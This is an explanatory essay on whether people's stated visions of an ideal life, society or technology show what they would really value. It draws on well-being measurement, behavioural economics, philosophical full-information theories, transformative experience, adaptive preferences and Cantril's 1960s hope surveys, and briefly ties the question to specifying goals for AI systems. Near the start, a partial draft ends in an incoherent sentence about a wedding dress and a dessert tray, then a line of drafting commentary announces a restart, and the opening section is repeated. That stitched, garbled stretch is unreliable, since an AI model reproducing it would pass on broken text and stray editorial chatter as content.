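# Whether people's visions of an ideal future are reliable guides to what they would value

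## What the question asks and how an answer could be checked

A stated vision is a person's description or rating, given when asked, of an ideal life, society or use of technology. Some researchers and reformers propose using such visions to guide public policy or the goals of advanced AI systems. The proposal assumes that people would value what they described if they got it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied parts of that assumption, but they do not all mean the same thing by "value", and whether the assumption holds depends heavily on which meaning one picks.

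Suppose a fifty-year-old bookkeeper says that in her ideal life she would have a secure income without paid work, and her days would be free for friends, a garden and the cello. She then gets that life. An investigator who wants to know five years later whether she values it could check at least five things.

- **Experienced well-being** is how she feels from moment to moment, measured while she lives through it. The investigator might have a device prompt her at intervals to record her mood. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider a cheaper method, day reconstruction, in which people go back over the previous day episode by episode and rate how each one felt.
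- **Life satisfaction** is her overall judgement of how well her life is going, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.
- **Later choice** is what she does when she is free to leave. If her old firm offers her a job, does she take it?
- **Later endorsement** is her own verdict afterwards, something like "I am glad I have this."
- **Informed preference** is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through, an idea that philosophers have spelled out in several rival ways. Nobody can observe it directly, so the investigator has to estimate it.

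In an invented set of results, her moods improve because she no longer commutes in the morning. Her life satisfaction slips from 8 to 7 because she now thinks she contributes less than she used to. When the firm offers her two days a week, she accepts. She still says without hesitation that she is glad she stopped. If she had known at fifty how much of her social contact came from the office, she would have asked for short hours instead of none.

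Her vision passes the tests of experienced well-being and endorsement but fails those of life satisfaction and informed preference. It probably also fails the test of later choice, though she may have gone back to work for companionship rather than for the work itself. The results can differ in this way without any measurement error, so someone who reports that "people like her do value a life without work" has to say which of the five tests they used.

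### Why each check can mislead

Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, points out that a policymaker can read life satisfaction scores and other well-being survey results as evidence that people have got what they wanted, or as evidence about the quality of their mental states. These differ because people want things other than mental states. The bookkeeper may want her garden to outlive her, and she may never learn whether it does. Adler argues that the surveys are poor evidence of whether people have got what they wanted.

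Economists have usually preferred to look at choices. They call what a person's choices suggest she wants her *revealed preference*, and what she says she wants or would choose her *stated preference*. A stated vision of an ideal future is a stated preference. The traditional objection to stated preferences is that, unlike choices, they have no consequences. But Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's real interests. They argue that the two are likely to differ when people passively accept a default, the options are complex, people have little personal experience, someone is marketing to them, or the choice involves trade-offs over time.

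Their model of timing bears closely on ideals. In it, a person gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later. An activity takes 4 units of effort and returns 6 units of benefit one period later. Well in advance, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the activity is worth −½(4) + ½(6) = +1 to her and she plans to do it. On the day, the effort is immediate and only the benefit is halved, so the activity is worth −4 + ½(6) = −1 and she puts it off.

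Suppose the bookkeeper sincerely describes a life with an hour of cello practice every day, but each morning she finds something else to do. Her plans suggest that she wants to play, but her behavior suggests otherwise. Beshears and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences cannot settle such a case without a further assumption about which of her preferences should count. They also think stated preferences deserve some weight, since it would be strange to work out a person's interests without consulting her own view of them. An interviewer can also ask about preferences when there is no choice to observe, such as asking a woman how many courses she wants at dinner while she is trying on a wedding dress or looking over the dessert tray. This flexibility seems to be a drawback as well as an advantage, because her answers may well differ.

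That last sentence came out garbled, so this is the complete section again from the start, replacing the partial draft above.

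## What the question asks and how an answer could be checked

A stated vision is the description or rating a person gives when asked about an ideal life, society or use of technology. Some researchers and reformers propose using such visions to guide public policy or the goals of advanced AI systems. This proposal assumes that people would value what they described if they got it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have all studied parts of that assumption, but they do not all mean the same thing by "value", and whether the assumption holds depends a good deal on which meaning one picks.

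Take a bookkeeper of fifty who says that her ideal life would be one without paid work, on a secure income, with her days free for friends, a garden and the cello. Suppose she gets it. Five years later an investigator wants to know whether she values it, and there are at least five things to check:

- her experienced well-being, meaning how she feels from moment to moment while she lives this life;
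- her life satisfaction, meaning her overall judgement of how well her life is going, usually on a scale from 0 to 10;
- her later choices, such as whether she takes a job if her old firm offers one;
- her later endorsement, something like "I am glad I have this";
- her informed preference, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through, an idea that philosophers have spelled out in several rival ways.

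In one invented set of results, her moods improve because her mornings no longer begin with a commute. Her life satisfaction slips from 8 to 7 because she thinks she contributes less than she used to. When the firm offers her two days of work a week, she accepts. She is still glad she stopped, and says so without hesitation. But if she had known at fifty how much of her social contact came from the office, she would have asked for short hours rather than no work.

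Her vision passes the tests of experienced well-being and endorsement but fails those of life satisfaction and informed preference. It probably fails the test of later choice too, though she may have gone back for companionship rather than for the work. These results can differ even if every measurement is accurate. Someone who reports that "people like her do value a life without work" therefore has to say which of the five tests they used.

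### Why each check can mislead

Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, points out that a policymaker can read well-being surveys, such as those that measure life satisfaction, as evidence that people have got what they wanted or as evidence about the quality of their mental states. These differ because people want things besides mental states. The bookkeeper may want her garden to outlive her, and she will never learn whether it does. Adler argues that the surveys are poor evidence of whether people have got what they wanted.

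Economists have usually preferred to study what people choose rather than what they say. They call what a person's choices suggest she wants her revealed preference, and what she says she wants or would choose her stated preference. A vision of an ideal future is a stated preference on a large scale, so it is open to the usual objection that statements, unlike choices, have no consequences. But choices can also mislead. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from a person's real interests and list conditions under which the two are likely to differ: when people passively accept a default, when the options are complex, when they have little personal experience, when someone is marketing to them, and when the benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

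Their model of timing bears closely on ideals. In it, a person gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later. Suppose an activity takes 4 units of effort and returns 6 units of benefit one period later. When she considers it well in advance, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so the activity is worth −½(4) + ½(6) = +1, and she plans to do it. On the day, the effort gets full weight and the benefit still gets half, so the activity is worth −4 + ½(6) = −1, and she puts it off.

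Suppose a bookkeeper sincerely describes an ideal life that includes an hour of cello practice every day, but each morning she finds something else to do. Her description and her behavior give conflicting evidence about whether she wants to play. Beshears and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences cannot settle such a case without a further assumption about which preferences should count. They also give stated preferences some weight, since it would be strange to work out a person's interests without considering her own view of them.

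One possible tie-breaker is whether people endorse an outcome afterwards. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed a similar test for "nudges", which are changes in how a choice is set up that steer people without removing options. A nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) concedes that this leaves open whether the judgement comes before or after the nudge, and whether it is the person's actual judgement or the one she would reach with full information and no bias. He imagines Mary, whose default health insurance is a cheap plan with thin coverage. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default were an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would like that too. Her endorsement would be sincere either way, so it can't be used to decide which plan to give her. Sunstein replies that the criterion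 would still rule out a plan Mary came to hate. That seems right, but the criterion can't be used to rank the plans she would endorse.

An answer is harder to check when the change is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that gives people knowledge they could not have had without it and reshapes their core preferences and goals. Parenthood is the usual example. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that people's own judgement may give no single answer about such decisions, because they might be happy with whichever option they chose. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, thinks a woman can decide rationally about motherhood by relying on what others say of it, but she considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they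 are glad that their particular children exist. Someone who has built a life around not working could be similarly unreliable.

### Wanting and feeling

Several of these disagreements rest on a distinction that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) drew in *Back to Bentham?* between two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome gets in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how the outcome feels, which is roughly what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in the eighteenth century.

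Their illustration is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally. The other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast, but he forgets it by the next morning, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility. An economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that both toasters serve him equally well. One could add that he would not mention the shock if asked to describe his ideal kitchen.

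To compare whole stretches of life, one needs a rule for adding up moments. Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a moment, with zero for moments that are neither good nor bad. They then propose three axioms. Adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged. Raising the level of any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. Given some technical conditions, it follows that total utility ranks episodes by

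∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and equals zero at zero. Only the time a person spends at each level matters, and the order does not. A miserable first year without work followed by four good ones therefore counts the same as four good years followed by a miserable one. The bookkeeper, judging her life as a whole, may care a great deal whether it is getting better or worse, so her life satisfaction could differ between the two sequences even though the integral does not.

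Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility a relevant standard, and they do not claim that feeling is all that matters. This limit matters for stated visions because a vision usually combines a belief about how the future will feel, which they call predicted utility, with a view about what is worth having. Mood records can show that the belief was wrong, but they cannot by themselves show that someone was wrong to want the life for another reason, such as independence.

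Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, reject both decision utility and experience utility as a sole standard for policy. A standard based on choice cannot detect bad choices, because it assumes that whatever people choose makes them better off. A standard based on feeling leaves out meaning and capabilities, which people care about even when they have little effect on mood. They recommend a combination of the two that varies with the context. This leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever combines them, but it is hard to see a simpler standard that would handle both the toaster and bookkeeper cases.

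### A life, a society, a technology

A person's vision of an ideal future can concern their own life, a whole society ("nobody should have to work for a living"), or what a technology should do ("machines should take over the drudgery"). The wording can be nearly the same in all three cases, but the evidence that bears on each is quite different.

Even if the bookkeeper's life passed all five checks, it would be weak evidence about a society without paid work. She stopped working while other people kept staffing the hospital and running the trains. Her free time may have been pleasant partly because it was unusual, or unpleasant because her friends were at the office, and either effect would change if everyone stopped working. She could also go back to work, but people in a society without paid work may have no jobs to return to, so their later choices can't serve as a check. People who grow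 up in that society may also endorse it for the same reason Mary endorses her insurance.

People also have nobody to ask whether they would value the future they imagine. Beshears and colleagues observe that people learn what is good for them largely through feedback, and that a middle-aged worker gets almost none on whether she is saving enough for retirement. She could look at older people, but each generation faces different financial circumstances. The argument applies more strongly to a society that nobody has lived in, because it has no older generation to look at.

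Visions involving technology are complicated because they can describe an end, a means or both. Sunstein gives the example of a satellite navigation device, where the driver chooses the destination and the device picks the route. People may be good judges of their ends but poor judges of the means, though Sunstein grants that the line between the two is not always clear. "Machines should take over the drudgery" sounds like a means, and the speaker may not have said what end it serves.

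The question matters for value specification, the work of deciding what goals or standards an AI system should act on and expressing them in a form it can use. If developers use people's stated visions as those goals, a capable system could bring about what people described, including parts they would not want once they had them.

### Two ways of being accurate

Any vision of an ideal future includes a prediction of how that future would feel, which psychologists call an affective forecast. They measure the accuracy of these forecasts in two ways, both described in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021). For absolute accuracy, they subtract the feeling a person later reports from the feeling that person predicted. For relative accuracy, they correlate predictions with later reports across a group.

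Suppose four people predict how they will feel, from 0 to 10, in a life without paid work, and then live it.

| Person | Predicted | Later reported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Carl | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Dina | 6 | 4 | +2 |

Every prediction is two points too high, so absolute accuracy is poor. But the predictions rank people correctly, from Ana as the happiest to Dina as the least happy, and their correlation with actual happiness is exactly 1. Whether these people are good forecasters depends on what the forecast is for. The psychologist Samuel Gosling, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, gives the example of a clinic that wants to know which clients will take a positive HIV test hardest, so that it can prepare them. A correct ranking is enough for this, even if every prediction is two points too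 high.

Choosing among futures also requires a ranking, but of options rather than people. If the same four people predicted 8, 7, 6 and 5 for a second option, a life of short hours, and those predictions would turn out exactly right, the correlation across people would be perfect for both futures. Yet each person would expect to be one point happier without work, choose it, and end up one point less happy than short hours would have made them. A high correlation across people is therefore no evidence that any of them can pick the better future. To test that, a researcher would have to compare each person's predictions with that same person's reports across several options.

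If someone overrates every option by the same two points, the error cancels and she still chooses correctly. It doesn't cancel when one option is her present life, because she knows from experience how that feels. Suppose Carl rates how he feels in his present job at 6. He predicts 7 without work, quits, and ends up at 5. Stated visions very often compare an imagined future with a familiar present in this way, so absolute accuracy matters as well as the ranking of the options.

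## Philosophical accounts of what a person would value on reflection

Informed preference is the only one of the five tests of the bookkeeper's life without paid work that nobody can carry out. Many philosophers nevertheless treat it as the standard. They hold that something is good for a person because she would want it if she really understood it, so the other tests are at best evidence of what she would want with that understanding.

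Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two cases that make it attractive to define a person's good by what she would want with better information. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple but would love the taste. Both are misled by their actual wants, and better information would correct them. Loeb (1995), who criticizes such theories in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, grants the appeal of thinking that a person's good depends on something in her, since it is hard to see why she would take an interest in a good that had no connection with what moves her.

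### Three ways to correct a vision

Henry Sidgwick gave an early account of this kind in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that the desirable is what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of the state of attainment". Consider a bookkeeper whose ideal future is to stop working and have time for her friends, her garden and the cello. An investigator would list her options (stay full-time, cut down to two days a week or stop altogether) and forecast how each would turn out. From the intellectual part of the forecast, she would learn that most of her conversation happens at the office and that her friends work until six. From the emotional part, she would feel what a rainy weekday is like after a year at home. If she then wanted to work two days a week, her vision of stopping altogether was mistaken, though she may still want the friends,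 the garden and the cello.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing the desires themselves through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the available relevant information to bear on a desire, repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and the desire is rational if it survives. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) repeats Brandt's example of a Harvard professor weighing a job offer in Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after such therapy. Brandt thought the therapy would weaken desires that grew out of an untypical experience or an early deprivation. The bookkeeper may want never to work again because of one bullying manager, and she may put "a secure income" first because the money ran out when she was a child. Her forecast of the future could still be perfectly accurate, so Sidgwick's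 method might not change these desires, while Brandt's would weaken them.

However, repeatedly and vividly picturing facts can also remove a harmless desire. Allan Gibbard pointed out in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that someone who kept the workings of other people's digestion vividly in mind might lose all wish to eat with others. That would hardly show that eating with others had been a mistake.

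Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, treats the informed person as an adviser to her actual self. He imagines an actual person, A, and a version of her, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings and reasons faultlessly about means and ends. Something is good for A if it satisfies what A+ would want A to want, were A+ to find herself in A's actual situation.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear fluids would soon help, even with his homesickness. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them, but he would still want Lonnie to want them. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, which Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects.

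Asking A+ for advice matters because her needs may be quite different from A's. A+ already has all the information, so she needs no more, but she may well want A to look for some. Similarly, a fully informed bookkeeper might find the gardening club's conversation tedious, but that would be irrelevant to her advice. She is advising a woman of fifty with modest musical talent who makes friends slowly, and mostly at work. She might recommend two days a week at the office, or stopping work altogether but joining an orchestra first.

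In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies improving on people's desires in this way, rather than using the desires they have, if desires are what make things good. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to charge it. Sobel replies that an improved desire can match what the option would really be like, which is not a fact about value. If the bookkeeper pictures spending free days with friends who will actually be at work, her desire is not, in the fullest sense, for the life she would get.

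This seems to be the best available justification for correcting a stated vision, but it supports correcting her picture of the life much more than it supports replacing her tastes.

### Can one mind compare the lives?

A perfect forecast has to include what each life is like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the full-information approach unworkable. For example, an adviser comparing all the first kisses a person might have must know each of them as a first kiss, which is impossible after the first one. Murphy (1999) quotes a more general objection, that the limitations full information removes help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. Murphy likens this to Michael Sandel's objection that John Rawls's imagined contractors, who choose principles of justice without knowing who they are, may be too detached from any particular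 life to choose at all.

The same difficulty arises on a small scale in taste tests. Sobel's later paper describes the precautions for finding out which ice cream someone likes best: cleanse the palate between flavors, keep hunger constant, and vary the order. No one has a similar way to clear away the effects of experiencing one life before experiencing another.

Suppose the bookkeeper's adviser learns about two lives by living each of them for five years in imagination. If she came to each one fresh, she would rate full leisure 6 out of 10 and short hours 7. But the life she lives first changes how she sees the second. After five years of leisure, the office seems noisy and pointless, and after five years of short hours, an empty week seems like idleness. Suppose this lowers her rating of whichever life she lives second by 2 points.

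| Order | Leisure | Short hours | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure first | 6 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Leisure |
| Short hours first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 7 | Short hours |

In both rows, she has lived both lives by the end, but which one she prefers still depends on the order. Reversing the order changes her preference whenever the carry-over (here 2 points) is larger than the gap between the lives (here 1 point), and the carry-over is probably large between very different lives.

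An experimenter would average the scores from the two orders, which gives leisure 5 and short hours 6. That works only because the penalty is the same in both directions. If leisure spoiled her for short hours by 4 points, and short hours spoiled her for leisure by 1, the averages would be 5.5 for leisure and 5 for short hours. Leisure would score higher because it did more to spoil her for the other life. The experimenter could instead wipe her memory after each life and restore everything at the end, but her temperament when she received the memories would probably suit one life better than the other. Two copies of her could each live one life unspoiled, but then neither copy could compare the two lives.

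In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) doubts that there is any bird's-eye point of view from which to compare the lives a person might lead. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, contrasts choosing a life with choosing peach ice cream over licorice, which leaves a person's tastes as they were. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or suppress them. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference.

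Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine but does not show that one is impossible. He also suggests repairing the account by limiting "full information" to what the person herself is capable of knowing.

Railton anticipated some of this. He compared the problem to that of instruments that disturb what they measure, but gave two reasons to hope for a definite answer. First, people can often tell how a desire would change after one limited change in belief, and a large change might be a series of limited ones if their order does not matter. He called this "a big 'if'", and the bookkeeper's table shows why. Second, people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so fixing all of A+'s beliefs might largely determine her desires. This is an empirical claim and presumably has exceptions, since two sisters can know the same things about the family shop and want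 opposite things from it.

Norlin's repair does not provide a way to rank every life a person could lead, but this probably matters little for checking a stated vision. For example, a few facts about who the bookkeeper eats lunch with are mostly enough to judge whether she should have asked for short hours.

### Why listen to the adviser?

Rosati also asks why a self so changed should have any authority over the actual one. Her example, as Norlin summarizes it, is a person who freely points out her friends' faults. The changed self who advises her needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, and with that empathy she will want the person to stop. But the person has no empathy, so why should the wishes of an empathetic stranger move her? Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like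 her to.

Railton's setup partly answers this objection, because the adviser recommends what suits the actual person, not what the adviser would enjoy. Sobel adds that people often defer to better-informed judgement without feeling alienated by it. For example, travelers ask locals where to eat, and parents tell children to try something because they might like it. Sarch (2010) challenges the premise that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. Rosati also worries that a person's ideals about who to be may conflict with her present motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that those ideals are among her motives, so her informed self can take them into account.

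In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) gives the example of David, who is miserable abroad and thinks of turning on the radio. He doesn't know that a music festival is taking place nearby. Would a fully informed David want him to go? If the answer depends on David's present love of music, then his good depends on attitudes he already has, but Railton wanted it to be independent of them. If it depends on a love of music that only the informed David has, then the actual David, who feels nothing for music, has no reason to go. And if observers cannot tell what the informed David would want, Zhuang thinks the account risks being circular.

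This may be too strict. Railton counts a person's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that determine what is good for him, and a David who would start to enjoy music at the festival is much like Sobel's pineapple skeptic. The objection is stronger when the new taste would appear only in someone with a very different mind. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) offers one way to separate these cases. It holds that a person's informed self can reasonably want her to want something only if information it could reliably convey to her would support that desire. On this approach, the fact about lunch has authority for the bookkeeper because someone could tell her and she would see why it mattered, while a recommendation she could understand only after becoming someone else would have no such authority.

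### Experiences that change the judge

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people cannot learn some things about an experience before having it. In decision theory, a person assigns a probability and a value to each possible outcome and chooses the option with the highest expected value. But someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, does not know what it will be like for her, so she has no basis for assigning a value to the taste. She can take a chance on a fruit, but in larger cases the experience also changes what she cares about. Paul imagines people deciding whether to become vampires. Every vampire recommends it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

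The argument raises two problems for the idea of a perfect forecast. First, the person cannot have the emotional half of Sidgwick's forecast until she has lived through the experience, because it is new to her. Second, her concerns change as she lives through it, so once she has the forecast, she no longer judges by the values that led her to ask for it. The kind of testimony Harman recommends might help with the first problem but does little about the second. Paul proposes that people should choose or refuse such experiences according to whether they want to discover who they would become.

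It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary visions. The bookkeeper has had weekends, long holidays and perhaps a spell of unemployment, so she has some experience of leisure, though ten years of it might be new to her.

Richard Pettigrew answers both parts in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person who does not know how much she would value an outcome can treat this like any other uncertainty. If she thinks leisure is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3 to her, she can give it an expected value of 6. She might base the probabilities on what happened to people like her. As for changes in values, Pettigrew proposes that she evaluate an option by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value it:

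V(option) = w₁·(past) + w₂·(present) + w₃·(future),

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the bookkeeper now values leisure at 9 and short hours at 6. If she stopped work, her later self would value leisure at 6. If she cut her hours, her later self would value short hours at 8. When the present and future selves count equally and the past counts for nothing, leisure scores 7.5 and short hours 7. If she gives the future self twice the weight of the present one, perhaps because it will be around for longer, leisure scores 7 and short hours about 7.3. Now add the woman she was at thirty, who was proud of her trade and would have valued the two lives at 2 and 6. With equal weights for all three selves, short hours wins by a full point, 6.7 to 5.7.

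Pettigrew's method yields an answer where Paul thought there might be none, but the answer depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew does not claim that rationality dictates a single correct set. The method also needs a common scale, because a woman who has grown hard to please may value a life she rates 6 more than her cheerful younger self would value a life she gave the same rating. And if the future self counts heavily, the bookkeeper has a reason to pick whichever life would make her easiest to satisfy, such as one in which she takes a drug that leaves her delighted with anything. She could give less weight to selves whose values are far from her present ones, but then she is again using her present values to judge the others.

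Krister Bykvist, whom Zhuang cites, questions whether the earlier view should count at all. He argues that how good a life is for a person does not depend on how she would have felt about it had she never led it. If he is right, the bookkeeper's vision at fifty may explain why she stopped work, but it has no bearing on whether stopping was good for her.

### Wanting little because one has had little

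People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, through a process they do not notice or control. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The two can look identical from the outside because both people are content, but only the Stoic chose her wants.

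Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction surveys can fail to show the hardship of people who live with lasting deprivation, because such people often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to keep their desires realistic. One of his examples is a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, who were by most accounts worse off.

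In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government program arrived, they did not consider their conditions unhealthy. If an interviewer had asked them to describe their ideal life, they might have described quite a modest one, and if they had then received exactly that, they might have sincerely endorsed it. Their endorsement would have been weak evidence that they had what was good for them.

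This argument can be taken too far. Nussbaum accepts that some adjustment is healthy, as when children give up wanting to fly like birds. An interviewer who calls every modest vision adaptive could overrule any poor person who asks for little. It seems fairer to ask why the person lacked alternatives, and whether they would want more if more options were available. The Indian women did begin to demand more once they had different information, as Railton's theory would predict. But Nussbaum doubts that information is always enough. A woman taught from childhood that she counts for less than her brothers may know all the facts about their lives and hers and still ask for less. To correct her vision, a theorist has to add the value judgement that she is entitled to as much as they are.

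### Is there one answer?

Most of these disputes assume that there is some fact about what a person would value on reflection, even if it is hard to find. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks whether there is. He criticizes a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable relative to a person because she would favor it after some idealizing process, such as learning all the facts or removing her biases. This view had been his own best guess about the nature of value.

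Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written into a slot in its design. Someone could make the robot as intelligent and well informed as they liked and check that its goal had stayed the same. People instead have desires, habits and principles that partly conflict, and the idealizing process is supposed to turn these into a definite set of values. Different processes could produce different sets, so something has to determine which is right.

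The obvious account is that a person would value on reflection whatever they would value with full information, but this has several problems. A fully informed being would be very different from the person. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons he cannot explain to the original. It is unclear whether this version has seen something precious or gone wrong. Two such beings might also disagree because they learned the same things in a different order, as the bookkeeper's adviser did. And facts do not settle conflicts between basic wants. If the bookkeeper cannot work out how to weigh independence against usefulness from what she knows now, it is hard to see how knowing everything else would help.

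One option is to define what a person would value on reflection by the process of reflection she herself favors. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for the goals of advanced AI, is similar in that it appeals to the people we wish we were. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she was about what to want. Even if she isn't, it is unclear why her opinions about reflection should overrule her other desires, and this approach doesn't allow for those opinions being wrong. One might reply that she should use the process she would favor if she were idealized, but this is circular, because idealizing her already requires choosing a process. Almost any process can also pass this test, including brainwashing that leaves its victim grateful for it.

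In one of Carlsmith's cases, an altruist learns that a certain novel turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic. He now thinks reading it would corrupt him, but if he reads it, he will think it opened his eyes. He can accurately predict the novel's effect, but he can't determine from that prediction whether reading it belongs in the process that defines his values. An experience machine that supplies endless bliss raises the same question, if people who try one come to regard bliss as the highest good.

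Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful. Many different processes of reflection might lead to roughly the same values, though nobody can check this. Even if the resulting values differ, they may overlap a good deal. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and he thinks torturing cats would be a mistake for him whichever plausible idealized self he consulted. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper can be fairly confident that a life without any company would be wrong for her, but there may be no settled answer to whether she should stop working or work short hours.

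Deferring to reflection is a good bet for someone with no firm view. If different processes of reflection lead to the same answer, she gains, and if they don't, no answer was better than another. But someone with a conviction she would fight for could lose it to a process whose result depended on which book she happened to open first. On Carlsmith's view, her possible selves are advisers, and she has to decide how far to trust each of them. He thinks this would be true even if they all agreed. When a friend worried that his idealized self might be a Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to become him.

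## Surveys of the ideal life and the ideal society

Surveys record the ideals that people state with whatever information and patience they have at the time, before any of the corrections that Sidgwick, Brandt or Railton had in mind. The advantage of surveys is scale, since researchers can ask thousands of people in dozens of countries the same question.

### Hopes in people's own words

Hadley Cantril, an American social psychologist, ran the first large survey of this kind around 1960 and published it in 1965 as *The Pattern of Human Concerns*. Native interviewers spoke face to face with 18,653 adults in 14 countries (World Database of Happiness, *Study Cantril (1965)*). *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot* (Easterlin 1974) reproduces the questions. Interviewers asked people about their wishes and hopes, and what their lives would look like "in the best possible light". If people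 hesitated, interviewers could prompt them with questions such as "What is missing for you to be happy?", and they always had to ask "Anything else?" before moving on. They then asked in the same way about the worst life people could imagine.

Only after this did he show her a picture of a ladder, numbered from 0 to 10. The top stood for the best life she could have and the bottom for the worst, and she said where she stood at present. A Nigerian farmer and an Ohio clerk who both answer 6 are therefore on different ladders, and each is reporting a distance from his own ideal. (Later experimenters found that the picture of a ladder itself influences the answers.)

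Cantril sorted the hopes into nine categories. Among Americans, 65 percent named something economic, 48 percent health and 47 percent family, while 5 percent mentioned social values and 2 percent politics. The most common single hope was for one's own good health, at 40 percent, followed by a decent standard of living, at 33 percent. Eleven percent mentioned leisure time, and another 11 percent wanted things to stay as they were.

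Easterlin reprints Cantril's figures for 12 of the countries. The last column below shows Cantril's totals divided by 100, which is the average number of categories each person mentioned.

| Country | Economic (%) | Family (%) | Health (%) | Categories per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 68 | 28 | 34 | 1.6 |
| Cuba | 73 | 52 | 47 | 2.4 |
| Dominican Republic | 95 | 39 | 17 | 2.0 |
| Egypt | 70 | 53 | 24 | 2.4 |
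| India | 70 | 39 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Israel | 80 | 76 | 47 | 3.0 |
| Nigeria | 90 | 76 | 45 | 2.9 |
| Panama | 90 | 53 | 43 | 2.4 |
| Philippines | 60 | 52 | 6 | 1.4 |
| United States | 65 | 47 | 48 | 2.2 |
| West Germany | 85 | 27 | 46 | 2.0 |
| Yugoslavia | 83 | 60 | 41 | 2.4 |

Economic hopes come first in every row. Easterlin thinks the similarity is unsurprising, because most people in any culture spend most of their time working and trying to provide for a family. That seems right, though "economic" covers very different hopes, such as a plot of land in India and a second bathroom in West Germany.

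The health column is stranger, because India in 1960 was no healthier than West Germany, yet 4 percent of Indians mentioned health and 46 percent of West Germans did. Indians named fewer hopes overall, but so did Brazilians, 34 percent of whom mentioned health. Perhaps Indian respondents thought good health was out of reach, or took poor health for granted, as the women Nussbaum described in Andhra Pradesh did. Perhaps a hope for more food, which a coder would probably file under economics, was in effect a hope for health. Either way, the column doesn't measure how much people valued health, because people answer an open question with what is on their minds, and they can value something a lot without thinking of it at the time.

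People's pictures of the ideal life seem to reflect what they currently lack. The World Database of Happiness reports the association between each kind of hope and people's positions on the ladder, using a coefficient that runs from −1 to +1. People who named economic hopes tended to stand lower (−0.27). Those who named health tended to stand higher (+0.29), as did those who hoped for peace or a better world (+0.44) or for things to stay as they were (+0.49). The figures pool all the countries, so some of this may reflect differences between rich and poor nations. Still, the natural reading is that people short of money hope for money, while people who have enough start to think about their health and the state of the world. The permitted prompt about what was "missing" can only have encouraged people to name what they lacked.

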